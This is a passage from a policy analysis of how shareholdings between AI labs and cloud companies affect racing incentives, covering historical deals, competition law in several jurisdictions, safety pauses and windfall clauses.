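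The equivalent in AI would be for Amazon to close Nova, or hand it to Anthropic, in exchange for more Anthropic shares. In Gan's model, losing one of three evenly matched labs lowers the racing hurdle by more than either Amazon's or Google's current stake does. Some of that benefit would disappear if Anthropic also took over the chips Amazon had used for Nova. Similarly, Uber could spend the money it saved by leaving China on competing elsewhere.

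Less competition between rivals can also attract newcomers. The Indonesian company Gojek began operating in Singapore later in 2018, after Uber had left. Training a frontier model costs much more than entering a taxi market, but several developers, including the leading Chinese ones, already have strong models and would be outside any cross-investment deal.

### The chipmakers that invested in ASML

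ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print circuits onto chips. In 2012 three competing chipmakers agreed to buy a combined 23 percent of it, with Intel taking 15 percent, TSMC 5 percent and Samsung 3 percent. They wanted ASML to speed up two risky projects: equipment for larger silicon wafers and a machine that used extreme ultraviolet light to print finer circuits.

The chipmakers paid ASML about €3.9 billion for the shares, and ASML returned that money to its other shareholders. The chipmakers funded the research separately, committing €1.4 billion over five years. Counting both sums as research funding would overstate it almost fourfold.

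Owning shares in ASML gave the investors a better reason to pay for its research. ASML could sell the new machines to anyone, so Intel was helping to develop equipment that Samsung would use to compete with it. As a shareholder, Intel would at least receive part of the profit on Samsung's orders. The shares generally carried no votes, which kept investors from using them to decide whether their competitors got the machines.

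It is hard to establish how much time the programme saved. Chipmakers began large-scale production with extreme ultraviolet light only around 2019, and the industry shelved the larger wafers. Chen's dissertation, which offers broader evidence, found that suppliers invest more in innovation when they share owners with their customers. One reason is that each side has less reason to fear that the other will take advantage of it once it has spent the money. But Chen qualifies the result for suppliers that mainly make capital goods, as ASML does.

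Anthropic resembles ASML in that its shareholders gain when its products improve. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all own shares in it and sell its models to their customers. Such investments tend to speed up development, because they pool money from companies that might each have hesitated to pay alone. But Anthropic also competes with these shareholders, so they have a reason to hold back that Intel didn't have with ASML, which has never made chips.

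### Microsoft's stake in Apple

In August 1997, when Apple was in serious trouble, Microsoft, its main competitor in personal computer software, bought $150 million of non-voting Apple shares. Microsoft also promised to keep making Office for Apple's computers for five years. The two companies settled a patent dispute, and Apple made Microsoft's web browser the default on its computers.

The price Microsoft paid for its Apple shares was probably the least important part of the deal. Apple still had more than $1 billion in cash, but few businesses would have bought its computers if they might soon be unable to run Office. Microsoft also had reasons to want Apple to survive, since it sold software to Apple's customers and was under antitrust investigation.

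Nothing suggests that owning Apple shares made Microsoft compete less hard. The shares cost what Microsoft earned in a little over two weeks that year, so even a large gain on them would hardly have affected its decisions about Windows. The deal probably left Microsoft with more competition than it would otherwise have faced, because it helped Apple survive. An investment that rescues a struggling AI lab could have the same result.

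### What changed in each deal

| Deal | Did a competitor leave? | Did control move? | What the investor received | Effect on competition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uber and Didi, 2016 | Yes, in China | Yes, over Uber's Chinese business | 17.7% of the economic benefits | Ended a subsidy war |
| Uber and Grab, 2018 | Yes, in Southeast Asia | Yes, over Uber's regional business | 27.5% and a board seat | Fares up 10–15% in Singapore |
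| Chipmakers and ASML, 2012 | No | No | 23% between three customers, generally without votes | More money for shared development |
| Microsoft and Apple, 1997 | No, and it may have prevented an exit | No | A small non-voting stake | Helped a competitor survive |
| Gillette and Wilkinson Sword, 1990 | No | No | 22.9% without votes | Almost no estimated change in prices |

Competition weakened most clearly in the two deals where a competitor left the market. In the other three, the investor gained a share of the profits and both companies kept competing. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic resemble those three, because Amazon is still developing Nova, Google is still developing Gemini, and neither can vote for Anthropic's directors. Five well-known deals can't establish a rule, but they are a reason to check whether an investment removes a developer from the race before calculating the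 size of the investor's stake.

### Higher prices and shared danger

Airlines with less reason to compete can raise fares, which harms passengers but doesn't make planes more dangerous. In AI, weaker price competition could speed up the race by giving labs more money for research. If Anthropic charged 5 percent more and customers bought as much as they did in the third quarter of 2026, it would have another $3.4 billion a year to spend.

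Airlines and cereal makers can also change a price, see what happens and change it back, whereas a frontier lab may have only one chance to be first. Drug companies are more like frontier labs, since a patent can give one company most of a market, but the loser can still develop something else.

None of these industries faces a danger that could destroy every competitor at once. More than half of the calculated effect of small mutual stakes came from each lab's interest in protecting its rivals from a catastrophe, so studies of fares, razor blades and drugs can test only the rest. The larger part of the effect disappears if executives treat shares in a rival lab like any other investment, without connecting them to the risk of a catastrophe.

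## Applying competition law

Competition authorities can block a company from buying a stake in a rival, or make it sell one, only if the stake meets a legal test. The tests in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Germany differ enough that authorities can challenge a purchase in one jurisdiction but not in another.

Suppose a cloud company that trains its own models buys 14 percent of a frontier lab. The shares carry no votes or board seat, but the cloud company gets the right to advise the lab's managers on important decisions, and the lab signs a large contract for the cloud company's chips. Google's relationship with Anthropic is much like this.

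| Place | What brings the stake under review | Advance filing | Likely position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | A purchase that may substantially lessen competition | None while the shares carry no votes | Open to challenge at any time, but hard to prove |
| United Kingdom | "Material influence", plus a size test | Voluntary | Depends on how much the lab relies on the investor |
| European Union | Lasting control | None | Outside the merger rules, but other rules apply |
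| Germany | 25% of the capital or votes, or "competitively significant influence" | Only if the rights add up to such influence | Probably outside, but close enough to need checking |

### The American tests

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main American merger law, prohibits a company from buying any part of another's stock if the purchase may substantially lessen competition. The law sets no minimum percentage, and it applies even if the buyer doesn't gain control. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled against the chemical company du Pont over its 23 percent stake in General Motors. The stake had helped du Pont sell paint and fabrics to the carmaker. Du Pont had bought the shares between 1917 and 1919, and the government didn't sue until 1949, so a cloud company's 2023 investment is still open to challenge.

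Giving up votes doesn't necessarily protect an investor from a competition claim. Dairy Farmers of America, a milk cooperative, had large stakes in two dairies that competed to supply schools in Kentucky and Tennessee. After the government sued, the cooperative gave up its votes in one of them and argued that it could no longer control that dairy. In 2005 a federal appeals court held that the arrangement could lessen competition even without control, because the owners shared an interest in higher profits.

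Section 7 exempts a buyer that acquires shares solely for investment and doesn't use them, by voting or otherwise, to reduce competition. A pension fund that owned 14 percent of a lab would normally qualify. The cloud company has a weaker claim because it competes with the lab, sells it chips and advises its managers. If it used its shares to delay the lab's models, it would lose the exemption.

The harder case is an investor that never interferes with the lab but works less hard on its own models because it would share the lab's losses. Lawyers disagree about whether an investor that only owns the shares is using them, and courts have rarely had to decide.

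The 2023 merger guidelines from the Justice Department and the FTC list a buyer's weaker incentive to compete as a possible harm, along with its influence over the rival and access to the rival's confidential information. To challenge such a purchase, the government could use an estimate like the earlier one of Google's racing hurdle, but it would have to persuade a court that real managers behave as the estimate assumes. Google and Amazon have kept releasing models since they invested in Anthropic, which would help the defence.

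The government may not be notified of the purchase in advance. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to report large purchases of voting shares and wait before completing them, with a basic threshold of $133.9 million in 2026. A 14 percent voting stake of this value would normally require a filing, but the cloud company could invest billions in non-voting stock without one. Convertible notes also don't require a filing until the holder converts them into voting shares.

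Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars the same person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations, with exceptions for small companies and small overlaps in sales. The agencies also apply it when one company places different people on both boards. The hypothetical investor has no board seat, so section 8 doesn't apply to it. In *Lina Khan on AI and More* (Krugman, 2026), Khan, who chaired the FTC until January 2025, recalled that the agency had looked for shared directors in the AI partnerships and had wanted to know whether the investments gave existing monopolists too much control over strategic decisions.

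### Material influence in the United Kingdom

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can investigate a deal that gives one company material influence over another's policy, meaning how that company is managed and behaves in the market. Material influence is the lowest of three levels of control. The next is de facto control, where the investor can in practice determine the policy, and the highest is legal control. If an investor moves up a level, the CMA can review the change as a new deal, as Macfarlanes' *Open and shut* explains.

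The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) may examine any shareholding of 15 percent or more and occasionally looks at smaller ones. A 14 percent stake is just below that threshold, but the CMA can also consider supply contracts and advisory rights. The deal must also meet a size test, based on the target's UK sales or the companies' combined share of a UK market. Once a deal is completed and public, the CMA normally has four months to refer it for an in-depth investigation.

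Amazon's investment in Anthropic did not meet the size test for UK merger review. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) describes $4 billion of convertible notes and a right to advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The CMA considered that such rights could contribute to material influence, as could a lab's dependence on one company for chips or distribution. But Anthropic's UK sales were no more than £70 million, and the CMA found that the two companies did not together supply at least a quarter of any product or service in the UK. It therefore never decided whether Amazon had material influence, although the technology trade association CCIA (2024) had argued that a minority stake without exclusivity would not confer it.

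In Google's case, the CMA did decide. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) concluded that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic, for several reasons:

- Google had no votes and no right to appoint a director.
- Other investors had the same or similar rights to advise Anthropic, and their interests might not match Google's.
- Anthropic bought compute from more than one supplier, sold its models through several channels and continued to raise money from a range of investors.
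- Internal documents showed a lot of contact between the companies, but it was mostly technical, and the CMA found no evidence that Anthropic was deferring to Google.

The law firm Weil notes that the CMA focused on the non-exclusive supply and distribution agreements. Google has since become a much larger supplier, but its minimum contract is only about 13 percent of Anthropic's total compute commitments, so the same reasoning would probably still help Google. It might not have helped Amazon in 2024, when Amazon was Anthropic's primary cloud provider.

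Google's advisory rights are in a side letter whose first version was signed in October 2022, but the CMA learned of them only in April 2024, while it was investigating Amazon. An authority that relies on public announcements can easily miss the most important rights.

### Why the Microsoft case failed

Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI from 2019, as it acknowledged. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) therefore focused on whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control. The CMA opened the case in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman.

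It found that Microsoft had influenced those events but had not driven them, since OpenAI's executives and most of its staff had also pressed for Altman's return.

Microsoft's control of compute gave it more power over OpenAI than its formal governance rights did. The CMA concluded that Microsoft could still exert a high degree of influence through compute, even after the companies loosened their exclusivity in January 2025. In early 2023 OpenAI talked to Microsoft about a planned collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But OpenAI also found new investors, developed models independently and made deals that didn't suit Microsoft. In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy but not determine it.

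The CMA closed the case because Microsoft had not gained a higher level of control over OpenAI. It could no longer review Microsoft's original influence, as the deadline had passed by the time the partnership mattered commercially. In 2019 the CMA had seen no reason to investigate, because AI was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. The CMA stated that its decision was not a finding that the partnership raised no competition concerns.

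The size test would be much easier to meet now. The UK raised the sales threshold to £100 million in 2025, but Anthropic's worldwide revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and UK sales equal to 1 percent of that would exceed the threshold. A new test also covers some purchases by a company with at least a third of a UK market and more than £350 million of UK sales, even if the target sells very little there. This could let the CMA examine a large cloud company's investment in a young lab before it has many British customers.

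Even then, the CMA would have to show that the stake harmed competition. In 2020 it found that a 16 percent stake gave Amazon material influence over the food-delivery company Deliveroo, but it cleared the investment, judging that a stake of that size would not greatly discourage Amazon from competing with Deliveroo. A weaker incentive to compete might also slow an AI race, but a prediction about food delivery is weak evidence about frontier models, where the stake could be worth far more.

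### Control in the European Union and influence in Germany

The EU's merger rules apply only when an investor gains lasting control of a company, which means the ability to exercise decisive influence over it. A veto over the budget or the choice of senior managers could be enough, but a right to give advice or a 14 percent stake without voting rights is not. In 2024 the European Commission concluded that even Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI.

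Other EU rules still cover such a stake. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and Article 102 prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position. In 1992 the Commission used these rules to make Gillette sell its non-voting stake in the company that owned Wilkinson Sword's European business. Gillette was also a major creditor of that company and had rights to buy more shares, so the Commission expected the company's managers to take Gillette's interests into account. The US Justice Department had let Gillette keep the stake as long as it remained passive.

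Amazon similarly holds shares and convertible debt in Anthropic, so its lack of votes would not by itself decide a case in Europe. But Amazon's Nova models do not dominate AI the way Gillette dominated the razor market.

Shareholding can also make an illegal agreement easier to reach. In June 2025 the Commission fined the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo a total of €329 million. While Delivery Hero owned a minority stake in Glovo, the two had agreed not to hire each other's employees, exchanged sensitive information and divided up national markets. The Commission said that owning part of a competitor is not illegal in itself, but that this stake had helped the companies collude.

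Germany's merger rules are wider than the EU's. They cover a purchase that takes an investor to 25 percent of a company's capital or votes, and also any smaller stake that gives it competitively significant influence. In 2008 the German authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited the Austrian industrial group A-TEC from keeping a 13.75 percent stake in the copper producer Norddeutsche Affinerie. Attendance at shareholder meetings was low enough that A-TEC's votes could have blocked important decisions. A-TEC also knew the industry, which made its views more influential.

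The hypothetical 14 percent stake is slightly larger but carries no votes, so the Bundeskartellamt would need to find another source of influence. The advisory right might contribute, particularly if the lab also depended on the investor for chips. A supply contract would probably not be enough without some influence from the shareholding itself.

The 25 percent threshold covers capital as well as votes, so Amazon could approach it without gaining any voting rights. Its as-converted stake in Anthropic is 23.6 percent.

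Germany also has size tests. In 2023 the Bundeskartellamt considered that Microsoft had gained significant influence over OpenAI in 2019, but that OpenAI did too little business in Germany at the time for merger control to apply. In both the British and German cases, the investor gained its influence before the lab had enough local business to justify a review.

### The Google search case

The most direct attempt to separate Google from Anthropic came in an antitrust case about online search. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. That November the Justice Department proposed that Google sell its Chrome browser and its stakes in AI companies that could compete with search, including its Anthropic shares. The government wanted to stop a search monopolist from controlling a technology that might replace search, but it did not argue that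 Google had broken the law by buying the stakes.

Anthropic objected that a forced sale would reduce its value and make it harder to raise money. In March 2025 the government withdrew that part of the proposal, citing the risk of unintended consequences for AI. It asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments.

In September 2025, Mehta let Google keep Chrome and its Anthropic shares. He barred exclusive contracts for distributing Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. He also treated the growth of generative AI as a reason for caution, because it had brought new competitors and a great deal of money into the market. Both sides appealed in early 2026. Wheeler and Baer (2025), in *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era*, argued that the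 decision showed the need for new, forward-looking rules.

In 2025, forcing Google to sell its stake in Anthropic might have slowed Anthropic by making it harder to raise money. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, Google could sell with less disruption, so a forced sale would be more likely to speed up the race.

### What has happened in 2026

No authority appears to have announced an antitrust case against Amazon's or Google's Anthropic stakes by early December 2026. Criticism of the stakes has come mainly from outside government. In the week of Anthropic's listing, Khan told Axios that the stakes created "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators, as Lichtenberg reported. She had ordered the FTC's study of AI partnerships, but the agency brought no case against the stakes while she led it.

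Khan had explained one of these conflicts to Krugman in July. Companies that sell cloud computing earn more when AI models need more of it, so they may have little reason to make models efficient. She cited the Chinese lab DeepSeek as an outsider that had found a cheaper method. She is concerned as much about which kind of AI gets built as about how fast. An efficient model would save money and chips, but a lab could use the savings to train a more capable one.

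Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* argues for enforcement on different grounds, objecting to the circular flow of money between cloud companies and labs. This concern is mainly about financial instability, and an authority would still need to show harm to competition before acting under the merger laws.

An older FTC investigation of Microsoft bears more directly on racing. Bloomberg reported in March 2025 that the agency was examining Microsoft's decision to cut funding for its own AI projects after its deal with OpenAI. In February 2026, Bloomberg reported that the FTC was questioning Microsoft's competitors about how the company sells its cloud and AI products. If the partnership did lead Microsoft to reduce its own AI work, the FTC could treat that reduction as a harm, even though people worried about a race might welcome it.

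*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) describes the FTC's October 2026 inquiry into AI safety as a consumer-harm investigation under the agency's power over unfair or deceptive conduct. It is not an antitrust case. The agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC could use this power against a lab that misled customers about safety, regardless of who owned its shares. Anthropic has warned investors that the inquiry could force it to change the design of its models, so the inquiry could affect the pace of development even though it does not address cross-investment.

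### When weaker competition is the aim

Competition law treats a loss of rivalry as harm because customers usually face higher prices, fewer choices or slower improvement. However, people who fear an AI race may want slower improvement. If Google could prove that it delayed Gemini because of its stake in Anthropic, that evidence would strengthen the safety argument for allowing the stake, but it would also help a regulator challenge the stake under competition law.

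American courts leave little room to justify such a loss of competition by its wider benefits. In 1963 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that two Philadelphia banks should be allowed to merge because the merger might help the city's economy. In 1978 it considered a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings and bridges. The Court held that the society couldn't defend the rule by arguing that competition itself was dangerous, and that such an argument should be made to Congress.

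People who fear a race rightly point out that, although competition lets customers replace an unreliable product, nobody can avoid a catastrophe by choosing a different supplier. More competitors could also make each lab less willing to wait, as they do in Gan's model.

Defenders of competition can reply that less rivalry doesn't reliably make companies more careful. Khan told Krugman that the lack of competition after Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas, its last American rival, probably contributed to Boeing's later safety failures, though she also blamed a change in its internal culture. A lab facing less competition might keep the extra profit instead of spending any of it on safety. Companies could also cite safety whenever they wanted to avoid competing, and courts would struggle to tell whether they were sincere.

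The reply is particularly strong against relying on share stakes. A stake weakens the owner's incentive to develop both useful and dangerous abilities, does not bind other labs, and lasts only until the owner sells. The reply is less persuasive against a public rule that limits specific dangerous work at every lab, because the labs could still compete on price, quality and anything else the rule did not restrict.

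### What labs may agree about safety

Two laboratories that want to slow down together have to consider a different American law, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without a detailed inquiry. They assess most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to it. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) applies these rules to cooperation between labs.

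Joint testing of models, reports of accidents and common safety standards are the easier cases under competition law, since the labs can share what they learn and keep competing. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead suggests they may have left out unreleased models because they feared antitrust scrutiny. Labs can also work through an intermediary such as the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, the Forum has an agreement for sharing information but has published few details of how it works.

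A joint pause is much riskier legally. Under one proposal, a lab would tell its competitors when a model failed a safety test, and all of them would stop developing similar models until they had adequate protections. A court could see this as an agreement to restrict output, one of the main things the Sherman Act was meant to prevent. Yet Felstead thinks a pause may be the most useful form of cooperation.

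OpenAI's charter raises a similar problem. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. OpenAI could stop competing without an agreement. But the other project would presumably have to accept its help, and Felstead points out that the arrangement might then count as an agreement between competitors to limit output.

Several existing American laws and procedures offer partial protection:

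- The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will use the rule of reason for qualifying joint research. Labs that notify the government can also limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. But the law excludes agreements to restrict output, so it wouldn't protect a pause.
- The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act exempts exchanges of information about cyber threats. It might cover a newly discovered way to misuse a model in an attack, but probably not a general exchange of safety research. Congress let it lapse in October 2025 and then renewed it for short periods, so labs would need to check whether it still applied.
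- The Justice Department can review a proposed agreement and state whether it intends to challenge it. This gives labs some reassurance, but they have to disclose their plans and wait for an answer.

The Justice Department and the FTC had also published general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, but withdrew them in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, who later became FTC chair, voted against the withdrawal. Felstead recommends new guidelines and a narrow, time-limited exemption for pauses that respond to a specific danger.

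Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broader antitrust exemption, which would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. As the headline indicates, the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. That concern has some basis, since a pause among the leading labs could protect their position if it also bound smaller labs. A pause that bound only the leading labs would give smaller ones time to catch up.

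A lawsuit may test these rules before Congress changes them. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

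The consumers don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. They have to prove that the companies agreed to slow down, not merely that each decided to be more careful or discussed safety with the others. Google's stake in Anthropic could help either side. Courts are more willing to infer an agreement when a company does something that would be against its own interest without one. Google loses less by slowing down because it owns part of Anthropic, so a slowdown would be weaker evidence of an agreement. But the consumers could argue that the stake gave the companies a motive and an opportunity to coordinate.

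European law has a more explicit exception for useful agreements. Labs could defend a pause under Article 101 if it improved products or promoted technical progress, gave consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricted competition no more than necessary and left substantial competition in place. They would need evidence that the pause reduced a real danger and that a less restrictive measure, such as joint testing, wouldn't have done so.

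American labs may safely ask the government to slow all of them down. The Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors can lobby together for a law even if it would reduce competition. The labs would need to keep the lobbying separate from any private agreement to slow down before the law passed.

An investor's promise to limit its own research, such as Microsoft's former promise to OpenAI not to pursue AGI, would also count as an agreement. OpenAI could have defended a narrow limit as necessary for sharing its technology, since Microsoft might otherwise have used that technology to overtake it. A ban on all AGI research, including work that used nothing from OpenAI, would have been harder to justify that way. The promise was therefore more open to legal challenge than Microsoft's shares in OpenAI, even though it was probably the contract term that did most to keep Microsoft out of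 the race.

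## Choosing conditions for an investment

A regulator with the power to act on a stake and a lab's board considering an investor's offer both have to decide which conditions to ask for. The usual remedies come from competition cases and aim to restore rivalry. Someone who wants a slower race may prefer conditions that remove the investor's influence over the lab but still leave the investor with less incentive to compete.

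| Condition | Who can set it | What it changes | Sign that it has failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forced sale | Regulator or court | Profit weight, control and some information | The seller keeps its influence through supply contracts |
| Cap on the stake | Regulator or lab | Profit weight | Notes and warrants grow while the share count stays under the cap |
| No votes | Regulator, lab or investor | Control | The lab changes its plans after its supplier objects |
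| Information barrier | Regulator, lab or investor | Information | The investor changes its research budget soon after seeing the lab's forecasts |
| Ban on exclusivity | Regulator or lab | Compute | One supplier still provides nearly all the lab's chips |
| Funding released on safety conditions | Investor or lab | Compute and the lab's own incentives | Every payment arrives on time and no release date ever moves |
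| Mutual share swap | The boards of two labs | Profit weight on both sides | Either lab sells its shares, or prices rise while safety spending doesn't |

### Sales and caps

A forced sale is easy to check and ends the investor's votes and access to private reports. It suits a stake that gives real control over a lab. But it is a poor way to slow a race, because the seller then has more to gain from beating the lab, and the lab keeps the chips it already has. A sale to another developer passes the seller's financial reason for restraint to the buyer, while a sale to pension funds removes it.

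A cap stops a stake from growing into control, but it also limits how much the stake can discourage its owner from racing. A cap that counts only issued shares fails, as Amazon's cap at Anthropic shows. A better cap would set a low limit on votes and a separate, higher limit on all holdings that gain value when the lab does.

An investor can also keep its shares and pay a bank to take over the gains and losses on them. The investor would still appear to own 14 percent of the lab but would no longer lose anything if the lab failed. If an investment is approved on the expectation that the stake will restrain the investor, the conditions therefore need to include a ban on such hedging and a minimum holding period.

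### Votes, information and exclusivity

An investor without votes still has a profit motive but can't vote to slow the lab. Suppose a new model would earn the lab 100 and cost the investor's own AI business 30. An investor with 20 percent of the lab would gain 20 from the release and lose 30, so it would vote for a delay. Without votes, it has to accept the loss. An investor that resells the lab's models might instead vote for an early release. Removing votes therefore makes the race safer only if the lab's own leaders are more careful than the investor. It doesn't work if the investor can still delay the release by delivering chips late.

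An information barrier should hold back forecasts of chip orders, prices and launch dates, which could make the investor hurry. It should let through an outside evaluator's findings on safety, because labs need those to trust each other's restraint. An auditor should check access records and also compare the dates when forecasts arrived with the dates of changes to the investor's research budget, because access records can't show what an executive remembers.

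A ban on exclusivity will probably speed a lab up, because it prevents one supplier from holding the lab back, as Microsoft once held back OpenAI. The ban does little if the lab has already promised most of its money to one company. For example, a lab with a $50 billion compute budget that must pay one supplier at least $45 billion has only $5 billion to spend elsewhere.

Leaving exclusivity in place might not slow the race. It would let a competitor control how fast the lab moves, and the competitor could use any chips it withheld from the lab to train its own models.

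### Paying for safety instead of revenue

Google tied some of its funding for Anthropic to revenue, and Amazon tied some of its funding to computing capacity. An investor could instead release money when an outside evaluator confirms that the lab has finished a set of tests before launching a model. The condition has to be specific enough for the evaluator to check. Anthropic's legal purpose, which Lévesque (2026) quotes in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, is to build advanced AI responsibly and "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and no evaluator could say on a given date whether the lab had done that.

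Such a condition would give the lab a reason to finish its testing, but often a weak one. The investor is buying shares, so a lab that misses the condition loses only the difference between this investor's terms and the next best offer. If a listed lab could sell the same $5 billion of shares to others at a 2 percent discount, missing the condition would cost it $100 million. If a month's delay costs the lab $1 billion in sales, avoiding that $100 million loss would justify about three days of testing. The incentive is stronger for a small private lab, or when the lab must meet the condition to receive scarce chips.

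An investor with its own models gains when the lab fails the test, so the investor shouldn't judge the result. The two companies could choose an evaluator together and pay it the same fee whether the lab passes or fails.

Safety spending alone may also reduce risk less than one would hope. In Gan's calculation, three racing labs must each spend 25 percent of their compute on safety instead of 5 percent. They respond by putting all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent. If the labs also face a common limit on capability research, the chance falls to 4 percent.

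### What makes cooperation possible

In the model that Askell and colleagues use, two companies each decide whether to develop AI responsibly or cut corners. Five conditions make responsible development more likely:

- **High trust:** each company expects the other to be careful.
- **Shared upside:** both gain a lot if both are careful.
- **Low exposure:** a careful company loses little if the other cuts corners.
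- **Low advantage:** a company gains little by cutting corners while the other is careful.
- **Shared downside:** both do badly if neither is careful.

A numerical example shows how shareholdings affect these conditions. Suppose each company gets 60 if both are careful and 30 if neither is. If only one is careful, it gets 10 and the other gets 70. Each company therefore does better by cutting corners, whatever the other does.

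If each company adds a quarter of the other's payoff to its own, being careful is worth 75 and cutting corners 72.5 when the other is careful. When the other cuts corners, being careful is worth 27.5 and cutting corners 37.5. Each company will therefore be careful if it is more than 80 percent sure that the other will be.

This doesn't work if only one company owns a stake. The company without one still does better by cutting corners in every case. The owner can work this out, so it cuts corners too. One-way stakes like Amazon's and Google's therefore don't produce cooperation in this example, even if the owner is willing to cooperate.

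Amazon's stake in Anthropic meets some of the conditions on Amazon's side. Amazon shares in Anthropic's success, loses less if Anthropic races ahead, and gains less by racing ahead itself. None of this applies to Anthropic, because it owns no stake in Amazon. Trust is also uneven, because a cloud provider sees more of a lab's plans than the lab sees of the provider's. The stake can also weaken the shared downside. In the example, when neither company is careful, the stake raises the owner's payoff from 30 to 37.5, though it wouldn't if the result were a disaster that destroyed both companies.

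The example may be too pessimistic, since real companies deal with each other repeatedly and can punish cheating. But Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress would make the contest more like a single round, with no later chance to retaliate.

### Swapping shares

A mutual share swap would give both labs a reason to hold back and, unlike a purchase, would bring neither of them new cash. At late-2026 valuations, Anthropic could exchange a tenth of its shares, worth about $110 billion, for almost 9 percent of OpenAI. In a race between three evenly matched labs, that would lower each partner's racing hurdle from 8.3 percent a month to a little over 7 percent. The effect is modest because the third lab isn't part of the swap.

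Swapping shares with a cloud company would do less. The same $110 billion would buy less than 4 percent of Amazon, and most of that stake's value would come from shops, warehouses and data centres that have little to do with Nova. Amazon could instead offer a share of the profits from its AI models, but it would decide how much profit to attribute to them.

A swap of stakes between direct competitors would face more legal risk than a one-way stake, since both would gain from higher prices. Lawyers and campaigners already disagree about simpler agreements on safety. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) opposes the antitrust exemption that the labs want. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether an agreement to slow releases needs special protection or existing law is enough.

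### The windfall clause

Under a windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, a lab promises to give away part of any extreme profits. The threshold might be 1 percent of the world's economic output, which is more than $1 trillion a year. A lab gives up little expected profit if it makes the promise while nobody knows who will win.

The clause makes winning less valuable, as a stake in a rival does, but it doesn't fund a competitor. If all three labs in Gan's model gave away half the prize, the racing hurdle would fall from 8.3 to about 5.8 percent a month. That is a bigger reduction than if every lab owned a tenth of each rival. If only one lab signed, only that lab would have less reason to race.

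This assumes that the whole prize counts as a windfall. A winner that earned $500 billion a year would keep all of it under a $1 trillion threshold, so the clause would not discourage a race for profits below that threshold. It also would not discourage a founder who wants to control the technology. A lab could avoid paying by moving profits to a related company that hadn't signed, so the clause needs to cover the whole corporate group.

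No frontier lab appears to have adopted a windfall clause. OpenAI once had something similar, a cap on shareholders' returns. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explained that without a cap the company might try to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. The 2025 restructuring ended the cap for Microsoft. OpenAI's nonprofit still owns part of the company, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) relays a New York Times report on its assets. Some of OpenAI's gains will therefore go to charity, but the other shareholders' returns are uncapped.

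### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI and to help it instead. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

If OpenAI kept this promise, the race would lose a competitor near the end, when a close contest is most dangerous. The leader could then spend longer on testing. But giving the leader chips and researchers would also speed it up, and a lab that expected such help would have a reason to reach the trigger first. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious enough. The promise would clearly have failed if a careful rival met the trigger and OpenAI kept competing.

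The promise probably no longer stands, and a rival's board would be unwise to plan on OpenAI's help. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's new principles had dropped it, although the charter was still on the company's website in late June. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The essay also defended commercial competition as a source of progress and a check on concentrated power.

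### A rule for every lab and the White House accord

Conditions on an investment bind only one or two companies, which limits how much the conditions can reduce risk. In Gan's model, if one of three labs cuts capability research from 50 to 5 percent of its compute, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 65 percent. If all three have to make the same cut, it falls to 40 percent. Even a milder rule for all three, which delays the most advanced AI by no more than a year, lowers it to 47 percent.

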